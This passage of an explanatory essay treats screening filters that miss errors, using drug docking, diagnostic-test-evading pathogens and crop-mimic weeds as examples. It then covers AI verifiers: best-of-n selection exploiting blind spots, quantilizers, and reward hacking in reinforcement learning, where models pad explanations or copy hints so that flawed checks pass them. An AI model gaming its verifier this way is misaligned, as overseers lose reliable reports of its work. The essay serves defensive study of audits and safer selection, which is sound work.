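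They also found that the rate of false positives depends on the concentration tested. Among 298 molecules chosen at random, 19% gave false positives at 30 micromolar but only 1.4% did at 5 micromolar.

Repeating the assay under the same conditions does little to filter out such molecules. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors of nsp13* describes a search for molecules that block one of the coronavirus's enzymes. Of 33 hits that the researchers retested in the same way, 27 passed again. When they then added detergent and made two other conditions more like those in a cell, only 5 of the 27 kept their strength. The two other changes, rather than clumping, may explain some of the 22 failures.

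### Molecules that cheat the score

Docking replaces the assay with software that fits a model of each molecule into a model of the protein and scores the fit. Chemists then make and test some of the highest-scoring molecules, often no more than a few hundred. Since 2016 the available libraries have grown from 3.5 million molecules to over 29 billion, because suppliers now list molecules they could make to order but nobody has made yet.

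In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked ever larger libraries of molecules against three proteins. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with library size, but the very best score improved faster than the rest. Some of the molecules with those scores had strained, unrealistic shapes, and the software had given others the wrong electric charges or misplaced their hydrogen atoms, so the scores did not reflect an unusually good fit. When the library had 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 for one of the proteins had misplaced hydrogens. Such molecules were almost absent below the top 100,000.

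Real screens of molecule libraries produce the same kind of high-scoring errors as best-of-n sampling. Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 is a "cheat" that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 cheats, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If the cheats always rank highest, a laboratory that tests the top 100 molecules wastes a tenth of its tests on the smaller library and all of them on the larger one. When the number of tests is fixed, a larger library raises the score a molecule needs to be tested.

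*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes another experiment, which tested suspected cheats directly. Researchers rescored top-ranking molecules with a second method and had 128 of them made, including 39 that the second method had flagged as likely cheats. None of those 39 detectably blocked the enzyme, while 57% of the other 89 did.

The second method also made mistakes. According to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), for each of three other proteins it flagged one potent molecule as a cheat. A slower method did worse, catching at most 24 of the 39 cheats and wrongly flagging 9 molecules that worked.

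Even among the 89 plausible molecules, 38 failed. Lyu and colleagues distinguish such ordinary errors, which occur throughout the ranking, from the rare cheats concentrated at the top. Removing the cheats does not fix the ordinary errors. *Co-folding* models, AI systems that predict the joint shape of a protein and a molecule, have not solved this problem either. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that they struggle to re-rank docking hits reliably.

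Yet larger libraries have so far given better results. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compares three searches for molecules that block beta-lactamase. Of the molecules tested, 2% worked when the library held 99 million molecules, 25% when it held 1.7 billion and 37% when it held 13.2 billion.

The first of these figures is weak because the smallest search tested only 44 molecules, and 2% of 44 is one molecule. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports only a twofold improvement between the first two searches, presumably because it counts weaker inhibitors as successes. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, which searched for molecules that bind a cannabinoid receptor, also found a higher success rate among high-scoring molecules in the larger of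 two libraries, but its smaller search tested only 34 molecules.

The improvement is consistent with the warning about cheats. The larger library contained more good molecules as well as more cheats, but the chemists knew roughly where the cheats were and took care to avoid them. Mailhot and colleagues say that cheats start to appear in about the top millionth of a ranking. That is one molecule in a library of a million, but 13,200 in a library of 13.2 billion, far more than they could test. They instead picked 241 molecules from roughly the top 50,000. They also considered only negatively charged molecules, the kind this enzyme binds. In the top group from the previous search, most of the few molecules without that charge were cheats.

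### A bacterium that two brands of test could not see

An infection that a test misses can spread, unlike a molecule that a docking program wrongly scores as good. The infections missed in one round of testing then give rise to those in the next, as in the model of repeated reweighting.

Chlamydia is a common sexually transmitted infection, and laboratories detect it by looking for a short stretch of the bacterium's DNA. In 2006, researchers in Sweden discovered a variant that had lost 377 letters of DNA from the stretch that the Abbott and Roche tests targeted. People with the variant tested negative on both tests and could pass it on. A third test, from Becton Dickinson, targeted a different stretch and still detected the variant.

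Swedish counties had chosen their tests before anyone knew about the variant, which makes the comparison between them close to a natural experiment. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, report these figures:

| | Counties using Abbott or Roche | Counties using BD |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests, first half of 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
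| Positive tests, first half of 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Positive tests, first half of 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Variant's share of infections, late 2006 and early 2007 | 20% to 64% | 7% to 19% |

In the counties where tests couldn't detect the variant, chlamydia appeared to be getting rarer while the variant was spreading. The manager's rising approval rate was misleading in the same way. Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the tests missed about 8,000 infections in 2006. In 2007, after laboratories had changed their tests, reported cases reached a record high.

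The variant seems to have spread from a single source. Of 48 samples from different places, 46 were identical in all six genes the researchers compared. The number of infections therefore matters differently than in a drug screen. More infections give the right mutation more chances to occur, but once it has, one surviving lineage can be enough to spread it.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Herrmann and colleagues measured the variant's share in only 12 counties, four of which used the BD test. People also travel, so the variant reached counties where it had no advantage over other strains. This spread probably makes the effect of the blind tests look smaller than it was.

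Other differences could make the effect look larger. The 64% comes from Dalarna, where the variant may have been circulating longer than elsewhere. The variant's share also differed by who was tested. In the BD counties, it made up 19% of infections at youth clinics but only 8% at antenatal and general practices. Herrmann and colleagues also left open whether the variant had some other advantage over ordinary strains. The steady results in the BD counties are good evidence that the blind tests missed infections, but they can't show how much of the variant's spread came from escaping detection.

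An evasive strain also needs a way to spread. As of 2008, researchers had rarely found the variant outside Sweden, though both affected tests were widely used. Herrmann and colleagues thought the networks of sexual contact through which chlamydia spreads might explain this.

Some laboratories were slow to fix the problem. *External Quality Assessment for the Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis in Urine* describes sample checks at Belgian laboratories from 2008 to 2012. Only 307 of 401 results for samples of the Swedish variant were correct, and two Roche kits still could not detect it.

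In 2019 the same thing happened with another brand of test, Aptima Combo 2. This time, a change to a single letter of DNA hid a strain first found in Finland. Unemo, Hansen and colleagues (2019) found in *Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis escaping detection* that the test had missed 2 of 158 infections in one Swedish county. According to *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection*, the strain was already widespread in Norway, where about half of chlamydia testing relied on Aptima Combo 2. Norwegian laboratories that used the test promptly added a second one with a different genetic target.

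### Malaria parasites without the telltale protein

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein made by *Plasmodium falciparum*, the parasite that causes the most dangerous form of the disease. The antibodies in the tests also bind to a similar protein, HRP3, so a parasite is most likely to escape detection when it lacks the genes for both. Researchers in the Peruvian Amazon identified the first such parasites in 2010. That same year, the World Health Organization adopted a policy of testing patients before treating them, which led to much wider use of rapid tests.

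*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* reports on a survey of 12,572 people along the country's borders with Eritrea, Sudan and South Sudan. It estimates that tests for the HRP2 protein would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because the parasites lack the gene for it. Genetic sequencing suggested that the HRP3 gene had been lost several times independently, while a single deletion of the HRP2 gene had recently spread to every region surveyed. The researchers think that HRP3 was lost first and that testing and treatment then strongly favored parasites that had also lost HRP2.

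The timing fits, but there is no comparison group of regions that used a different test, like the BD counties in Sweden. The tests also did not create the first of these parasites. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found parasites without the two genes in the country before rapid tests for HRP2 were in wide use. Many parasites were already missing the HRP3 gene, and something other than the tests, possibly chance, must have made that loss common.

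Losing a gene can also make a parasite less able to spread, and then evading the test helps the parasite only if enough people get tested. Suppose that 30% of infected people get tested, and that treatment halves the number of others each of them infects. Parasites with the gene then spread 15% less on average than they would without treatment. Parasites missing the gene have the advantage if its loss reduces their spread by less than 15%.

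If losing the gene reduces the hidden parasite's spread by 10%, it still increases by about 6% relative to detectable parasites with each round of infection, and takes about 42 rounds to rise from 1% of infections to 10%. But if only 10% of infected people get tested, testing reduces the spread of detectable parasites by just 5%, and the hidden parasite becomes rarer. Wider testing can therefore cause the hidden parasite to become more common.

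The choice of protein matters for the same reason. Feleke, Gidey and colleagues (2022) evaluated tests for a different protein, lactate dehydrogenase, in Ethiopia (*Field performance of Plasmodium falciparum lactate dehydrogenase rapid diagnostic tests*). The parasite uses this protein to get energy from sugar, so losing it would probably harm the parasite more than losing HRP2.

### Weeds that look like rice

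Barnyard grass is among the worst weeds in rice fields, and some of it looks very much like young rice. For centuries, Asian farmers weeded their paddies by hand and pulled up whatever stood out. Here the seedlings are the proposals, p is the chance that a farmer leaves a weed standing, and g is the chance that she leaves a rice plant standing. The weeds she overlooks produce the next season's seeds.

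A study of the plant's genome, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, supports this history. It traces the rice-like weeds to the Yangtze River region about 1,000 years ago. They descend from ordinary barnyard grass, but their shoots grow more upright, like those of rice seedlings. Their DNA shows signs of selection in regions containing 87 genes probably involved in plant shape. Fan Longjiang, a crop scientist quoted in Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), compares the process to unintentional domestication. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a researcher's account of the work, suggests that crop mimicry may be the only kind of mimicry in which humans are the ones deceived.

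Over so many seasons, rice-like weeds could have become common even if farmers were only slightly worse at spotting them. If one weed in a million looked like rice at the start, and such weeds survived weeding only 1.4% more often than the others, they would make up half of the weeds after 1,000 seasons. A difference that small would be nearly impossible to notice in any one season.

This case is the least certain because nobody measured the farmers' miss rate and no unweeded paddies from the period exist for comparison. The weed may also have spread partly because its upright shoots helped it compete for light among closely planted rice.

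Many farmers now use herbicides, which kill weeds whatever their shape. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* examined 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-growing countries and found several mutations that protect the weeds by changing the molecules that herbicides attack.

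## What reduces the risk, and at what cost?

When Norwegian laboratories added a second chlamydia test with a different genetic target, they were dealing with a blind spot. A second test would do much less for a manager whose only problem is that she reads too many plans, or that she always carries out the plan with the highest score. Which measure helps depends on which effect is causing the trouble:

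| Measure | Effect it mainly acts on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer proposals | More chances, top-score selection | Good proposals that nobody sees |
| Stopping after many rejections | More chances | Hard tasks left undone |
| Better proposals | More chances | A better source, and a new measurement of p |
| A second, different filter | Uneven blind spots | More checking, and fewer good proposals accepted |
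| Random choice among good scores | Top-score selection | Lower quality when the scores are sound |
| Less feedback, new tests | Adaptation | Slower progress for honest authors |
| Audits of accepted proposals | Uneven blind spots, adaptation | Expert time |

### How many proposals can a filter afford?

The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Mathematicians call this the *union bound*. It is the reason that the chance of any leak among n proposals never exceeds nbp. To keep that chance within a tolerance ε, it is enough that

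p ≤ ε / (bn)

With 5% of plans bad and a 1% tolerance over 1,000 plans, the manager needs a miss rate of 0.02%, a hundredth of her actual 2%. If she can't improve that much, the company can limit the number of plans she reads. At her current miss rate, she can read only ten. The other 990 include about 470 good plans that she would have approved.

The company can also treat the 1% as a budget to divide among sources. Ten plans from this drafting system use it up, but a more careful system with a base rate of 1% could send 50 before reaching the same limit.

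The union bound doesn't require the proposals to be independent, so it also holds for near-copies, though it is then stricter than necessary. If the manager approves or vetoes plans in families of ten, she can review ten families, or 100 plans, without exceeding her risk limit. But p has to be the miss rate for the plans she receives. A value measured on first drafts is no use once the developer has retrained the system on her approvals.

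A cap on n also limits the damage from picking the top-scoring plan. A plan can win best-of-n only if it is in the batch, so its chance of winning is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw. If one plan in 10,000 has an undeserved high score, the best of 100 is such a plan at most 1% of the time. This protection shrinks as n grows and eventually disappears. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly notes that best-of-n can find a rare exploit only if the original model sometimes produces it.

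### Better proposals, or a different source

Improving the drafts can reduce the share of approved plans that are bad as much as improving the filter can. Since the manager's approval multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by p/g, halving the odds that a draft is bad has the same effect as halving the miss rate. When nearly every draft is bad, a small improvement is enough to halve those odds. Going from 99% bad drafts to 98% does so, and lowers the bad share of the manager's approvals from 80% to 66%.

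It barely reduces the number of leaks, though. Out of 1,000 plans she still approves about 20 bad ones, whereas halving her miss rate would cut that to 10. A company that can't survive a single bad approval gains little until b is low. Better drafts may also contain subtler errors, and when errors are rare, human reviewers tend to miss a larger share of them, so someone has to measure p again after the change.

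After a long run of rejections, the manager can switch to another drafting system instead of giving up. Iyengar works out when this helps, assuming a perfect filter. Iyengar weights each task by the chance that the first system has failed every attempt so far. Adding some attempts by a second system helps only if it does better on the most heavily weighted tasks, so its ability on those tasks matters more than its average ability.

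Different systems often fail on the same problems. On a set of mathematics problems, the per-problem success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Switching between two such models would leave many of the hard problems unsolved.

### A second filter

The simplest way to strengthen a filter is to make it stricter, but a stricter filter also rejects more good proposals. Redwood's injury classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets at its strict threshold. If the score is wrong at the top of its range, raising the threshold can even increase the share of bad proposals among those that pass.

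Adding a different filter can remove more bad plans than using the same one twice. In the earlier example, the manager approved 999 of 100,000 bad plans, 900 of them with a tax mistake, and her own second reading left 810. If a tax adviser did the second reading instead, missing one tax mistake in ten and noticing no other kind of mistake, 90 plans with tax mistakes and 99 other bad plans would remain. That total of 189 is less than a quarter of the number left by the manager's second reading.

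The adviser reads only the plans the manager approved, which limits the work. But two filters reject more good plans than one. If each passes a random half of the good plans, a quarter get through both. And if the developer trains the drafting system on the adviser's verdicts as well, the system can adapt to the weaknesses of both filters.

### Choosing at random among the best

If the trouble comes from picking the top-scoring plan, the manager can instead pick at random from a larger group of high-scoring plans. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea into what she called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top share q, for example the top 10%.

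The method limits hidden harm, even if nobody knows where the harm lies. Let γ(a) be the original probability of action a, and c(a) ≥ 0 its hidden cost. Restricting the choice to the top share q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

Choosing from the top 10% of actions causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as taking an ordinary action, and choosing from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. Taylor also proved that no other method with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

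The guarantee is useful only if the starting distribution rarely produces ruinous plans. If an ordinary plan has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the company, a plan from the top 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If the original chance is one in 50, the limit is 200%, which guarantees nothing.

Best-of-n has the same kind of limit, with n in place of 1/q. The quantilizer's advantage is that q stays fixed as the batch grows. In the earlier example with one freak in 10,000 plans, the results for a very large batch are:

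| Manager picks at random from | Chance that she picks a freak | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| The top 1% | 1% | 2.6 |
| The top 0.1% | 10% | 3.1 |
| The top 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

With 100,000 plans, the top-scoring one has an expected quality of about 0, so choosing at random from the top 1% is far better. But if there were no freaks, the top-scoring plan would have an expected quality of 4.4, and choosing at random would lose much of that. The best q depends on how common the freaks are, which the manager usually doesn't know.

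MIRI also warns that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a manager picks from the top 12.5% in each of two decisions, any particular pair of plans can become 64 times as likely, compared with 8 times if she ranks the pairs and picks from the top 12.5% of those. This matters if the harm comes from a combination of plans that look harmless on their own, but not if each plan does its harm separately, because the harms then add up.

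The post *when to use quantilization* argues that the method gives the best guarantee when an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better. If hidden harm has a known limit, picking the top-scoring action may be better, since the loss can't exceed that limit. If hidden effects can be enormous in either direction, imitating ordinary behavior is the only approach with any guarantee. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from the score isn't a substitute for quantilization, because the highest total may still belong to a single action with unlimited hidden harm.

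Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested choosing at random among the answers an ordinary filter accepts. In their simulation, the filter accepted 40% of answers, and one in 40 accepted answers was unsafe. Unsafe answers had lower scores on average, but their scores varied much more. When they picked the top-scoring accepted answer, the chance that it was unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When they picked an accepted answer at random, the chance stayed near 2.5%.

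They also prove a limit for methods between these extremes. If κ is the unsafe share of accepted answers, the chance of choosing an unsafe one differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

where C is the factor by which the method multiplies an answer's probability, averaged over the answers it chooses. Random choice has C = 1, so the unsafe share stays at κ. None of these methods removes what the filter has already let in.

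The effects were much smaller with a real language model, and they depended on the scorer. Wachi and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of several hundred harmful requests, using one model as a safety filter and another to score what passed. With one scorer, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% for a single candidate to 13.4% for the best of 256. With a different scorer, it fell to 6.8%, and a compromise that limited C did worse, at 8.7%. Random choice is therefore a sensible precaution when the quality of the score is unknown, but it discards useful information when the score tends to rank good answers above the filter's mistakes.

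*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) explains that choosing randomly among high-reward states works well when few states have corrupted rewards. It helps only when the errors fall on states the system would otherwise choose, so it has no advantage if the corrupted states are scattered at random.

### Less feedback, and tests before training

Whoever runs the filter can limit adaptation by revealing less, either by rejecting proposals without explanation or by using a reusable holdout, but this also slows down honest authors. New tests help against a blind spot only if they check something different from the old ones. When there isn't time to fix every error, those that work on many tasks should come first, because training spread them most readily in the multiplication experiment.

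Developers can also measure a filter's errors before they train against it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, with models that had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an action. A program could work out exactly which facts decided each case. The researchers showed imperfect filters pairs of explanations, counted how often each filter preferred the worse one, and recorded whether it tended to rate explanations too high or too low.

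One filter checked only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the case. It scored the worse explanation higher 21% of the time, because adding irrelevant facts never lowered an explanation's score. After training with this filter, the model padded its explanations. The filter's score ended at 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward instead raised true quality to 0.87.

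Random errors mostly weakened learning, and errors that left the ranking intact did no harm. The measurements before training, along with a short trial run, predicted which kind of problem would appear but did not reliably predict its size. The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters. The method also needs a source of correct answers, which developers often lack.

### When do accepted errors take over?

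Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examine what a developer can do without such a source. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They begin with the conditions under which training makes matters worse. Let A be the share of a model's answers that the filter accepts, and h the bad share among accepted. They assume that the filter accepts every right answer, so right answers make up A(1 − h) of the total. Writing a prime for a rate of change, right answers become rarer when

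A h′ > (1 − h) A′

The left side is the loss from accepted answers shifting toward errors, and the right side is the gain from more answers passing. In this idealized form of training, the acceptance rate never falls, so reward can keep rising while the model gets worse.

To find when h grows, they assume that training always moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. For each group of answers, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely. With R for right answers, E for accepted errors and N for rejected answers, h grows exactly when

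(s_E − s_R) · (s_R − s_N) + h ‖s_E − s_R‖² > 0

The term with h is never negative, and it grows as errors make up more of the accepted answers, so common errors tend to become more common. The other term can be negative, but it is positive if the change that favors right answers over rejected ones also favors errors over right answers.

In the simplest case, the filter accepts one right answer and one wrong answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Small training steps then increase the wrong answer's share if it is currently more common than the right answer, and otherwise reduce it. Pure selection, by contrast, leaves the mix of accepted answers unchanged.

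Moya and colleagues checked the theory in a small simulation in which the filter initially accepted two thirds of answers. With the features they chose, the condition is met when more than 25% of answers are bad at the start. When the bad share started at 10%, right answers became more common. At 30%, they first became more common and then rarer, and at 50% they became rarer throughout. But changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or prevent it, so the starting share isn't enough to predict the outcome.

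### What the filter's own record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, tell whether the filter has accepted any errors, even from a perfect record of every question, answer, verdict and parameter change in training. Suppose every accepted answer is right in one world and some are wrong in another, but the filter gives the same verdicts in both. Training then proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. Any alarm that relies on the record goes off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

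Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough to identify them. For any labeling of the accepted answers as right or wrong, swapping every label leaves the record unchanged. A method that uses the record to judge a particular accepted answer must therefore be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labelings.

The same swap means that no repair is guaranteed to work. If a change to training makes errors rarer without making right answers rarer, it does the reverse when the labels are swapped. This applies to the KL penalty too, since a model that stays close to its starting point may keep the errors it started with.

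The proofs concern guarantees, and the possible labelings include absurd ones, such as one in which 5 is the right answer to 2 + 2. Someone who understands arithmetic can rule that out, so a monitor that reads the answers may work well in practice. But it relies on knowledge from outside the filter. Swedish laboratories likewise needed a different test to find the infections that the Abbott and Roche tests missed.

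### Using audits to correct training

An *audit* supplies the missing knowledge. Someone uses a better method to establish whether an accepted answer is right, and the result rules out every labeling that disagrees with it.

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training. They estimate which direction in the model's parameters makes the audited errors more likely, then move the parameters the opposite way. This could also make right answers rarer, since they depend on the same parameters, so they remove the part of the change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so with that rate unchanged, any drop in accepted errors is matched by an equal rise in accepted right answers.

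Let g be the direction that raises acceptance fastest, e the direction that raises accepted errors fastest, and e⊥ the part of e at right angles to g. With a correction of strength λ, errors become rarer as long as

λ ‖e⊥‖² > e · g

so the correction has to outweigh the push toward errors from ordinary training. If it stays effective throughout, the bad share at time t is at most

h(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

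D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors, and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. The original errors fade, but constant pressure from the filter can sustain a bad share of up to D/(4λκ). This result assumes the audits cover every accepted error the model produces.

The main experiment used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table. Every question came with a hint in which the last pair was right and the rest was wrong. The filter checked only the last pair, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers.

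| Training | Audits per run | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Corrected, all accepted answers audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Corrected, a random quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The acceptance rates after training are almost identical, although one model is nearly always wrong and the others are nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough because they were chosen at random and each error found was counted four times, to account for errors in the answers that weren't audited. This method would not cover accepted answers that had no chance of being audited.

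Removing the part of the correction that affects acceptance made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five of the twenty rounds, accuracy was 85% with this step and 66% without it. By the end, the correction without this step was slightly ahead, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of them. The audits seem to have mattered more than the removal step.

The experiment was a favorable case because it had one obvious loophole and the audits were always right. Human auditors make mistakes, and once their findings are used in training, the model can also adapt to what they miss. A developer should therefore keep some audits out of training and use them only to measure what remains.

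### How many audits are enough?

If a share h of accepted proposals is bad, m random audits all miss the problem with probability (1 − h)^m. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad proposal, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

m ≈ 3 / h

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. For 99%, the 3 becomes 4.6. The exact numbers are:

| Bad share among accepted | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
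|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |

Audits are therefore a low-effort defense against a blind spot whose mistakes make up a growing share of what gets approved. In the example of a drafting system retrained on the manager's approvals, tax mistakes made up 29% of what she approved after ten rounds. Nine audits by someone who knows tax law would probably have exposed the problem.

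Audits are a poor defense against a single leak. When 0.2% of approvals are bad, the manager approves about 476 plans out of 1,000, and on average about one of them is bad. To have a 95% chance of finding it, an auditor has to read 95% of the approved plans. With only 50 audits, the chance is about 11%, and it would fall to about 1% if the one bad plan were among 4,760 approvals. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), which studies partial checks of AI-generated text, finds the same pattern. It recommends increasing the checks in line with the number of claims or limiting the length of the text.

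Measuring a particular kind of error takes more audits than detecting that something is wrong. In simulations for *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), when 1% of the labeled errors were of the relevant kind, about 35% of audits with 100 labels found none. An estimate's precision depends on the number of relevant errors found, so if these become a hundred times rarer, the auditor needs about a hundred times as many labels.

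When m audits find no errors, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 3/m on the share of bad items, with 95% confidence. *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics problems, reports no errors in 209 audited problems, so the upper limit is 1.4%. Many of the problems were variants from the same family and could share a fault. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%.

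How auditors choose what to examine also matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes regular checks of whether people still understand the research that AI systems do for them. Auditors would mostly use their own judgment to select work, such as important or novel research, but would pick some items at random or by sampling across teams. Targeted audits can find more problems per hour, for example if they focus on proposals accepted after many rejections. But without random audits, nobody can tell whether a rise in failures reflects worse work or better targeting.

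All these figures assume an auditor who recognizes every bad proposal. If the auditor misses a share r of them, the number of audits needed rises to about 3/(h(1 − r)). The manager who overlooks tax mistakes would miss 81% of her own bad approvals on a second reading, so she would need about five times as many audits as a perfect auditor. An auditor with exactly her blind spots would miss every bad plan she had approved, no matter how many audits were done.

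The main drawback of auditing is the time it takes. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), reviews of a language model's verdicts took 2.2 to 3.4 minutes each. At that rate, the 299 audits for a bad share of 1% would take 11 to 17 hours. Auditing a business plan or a mathematical proof could easily take a day, so 299 of those audits would take more than a year of work.
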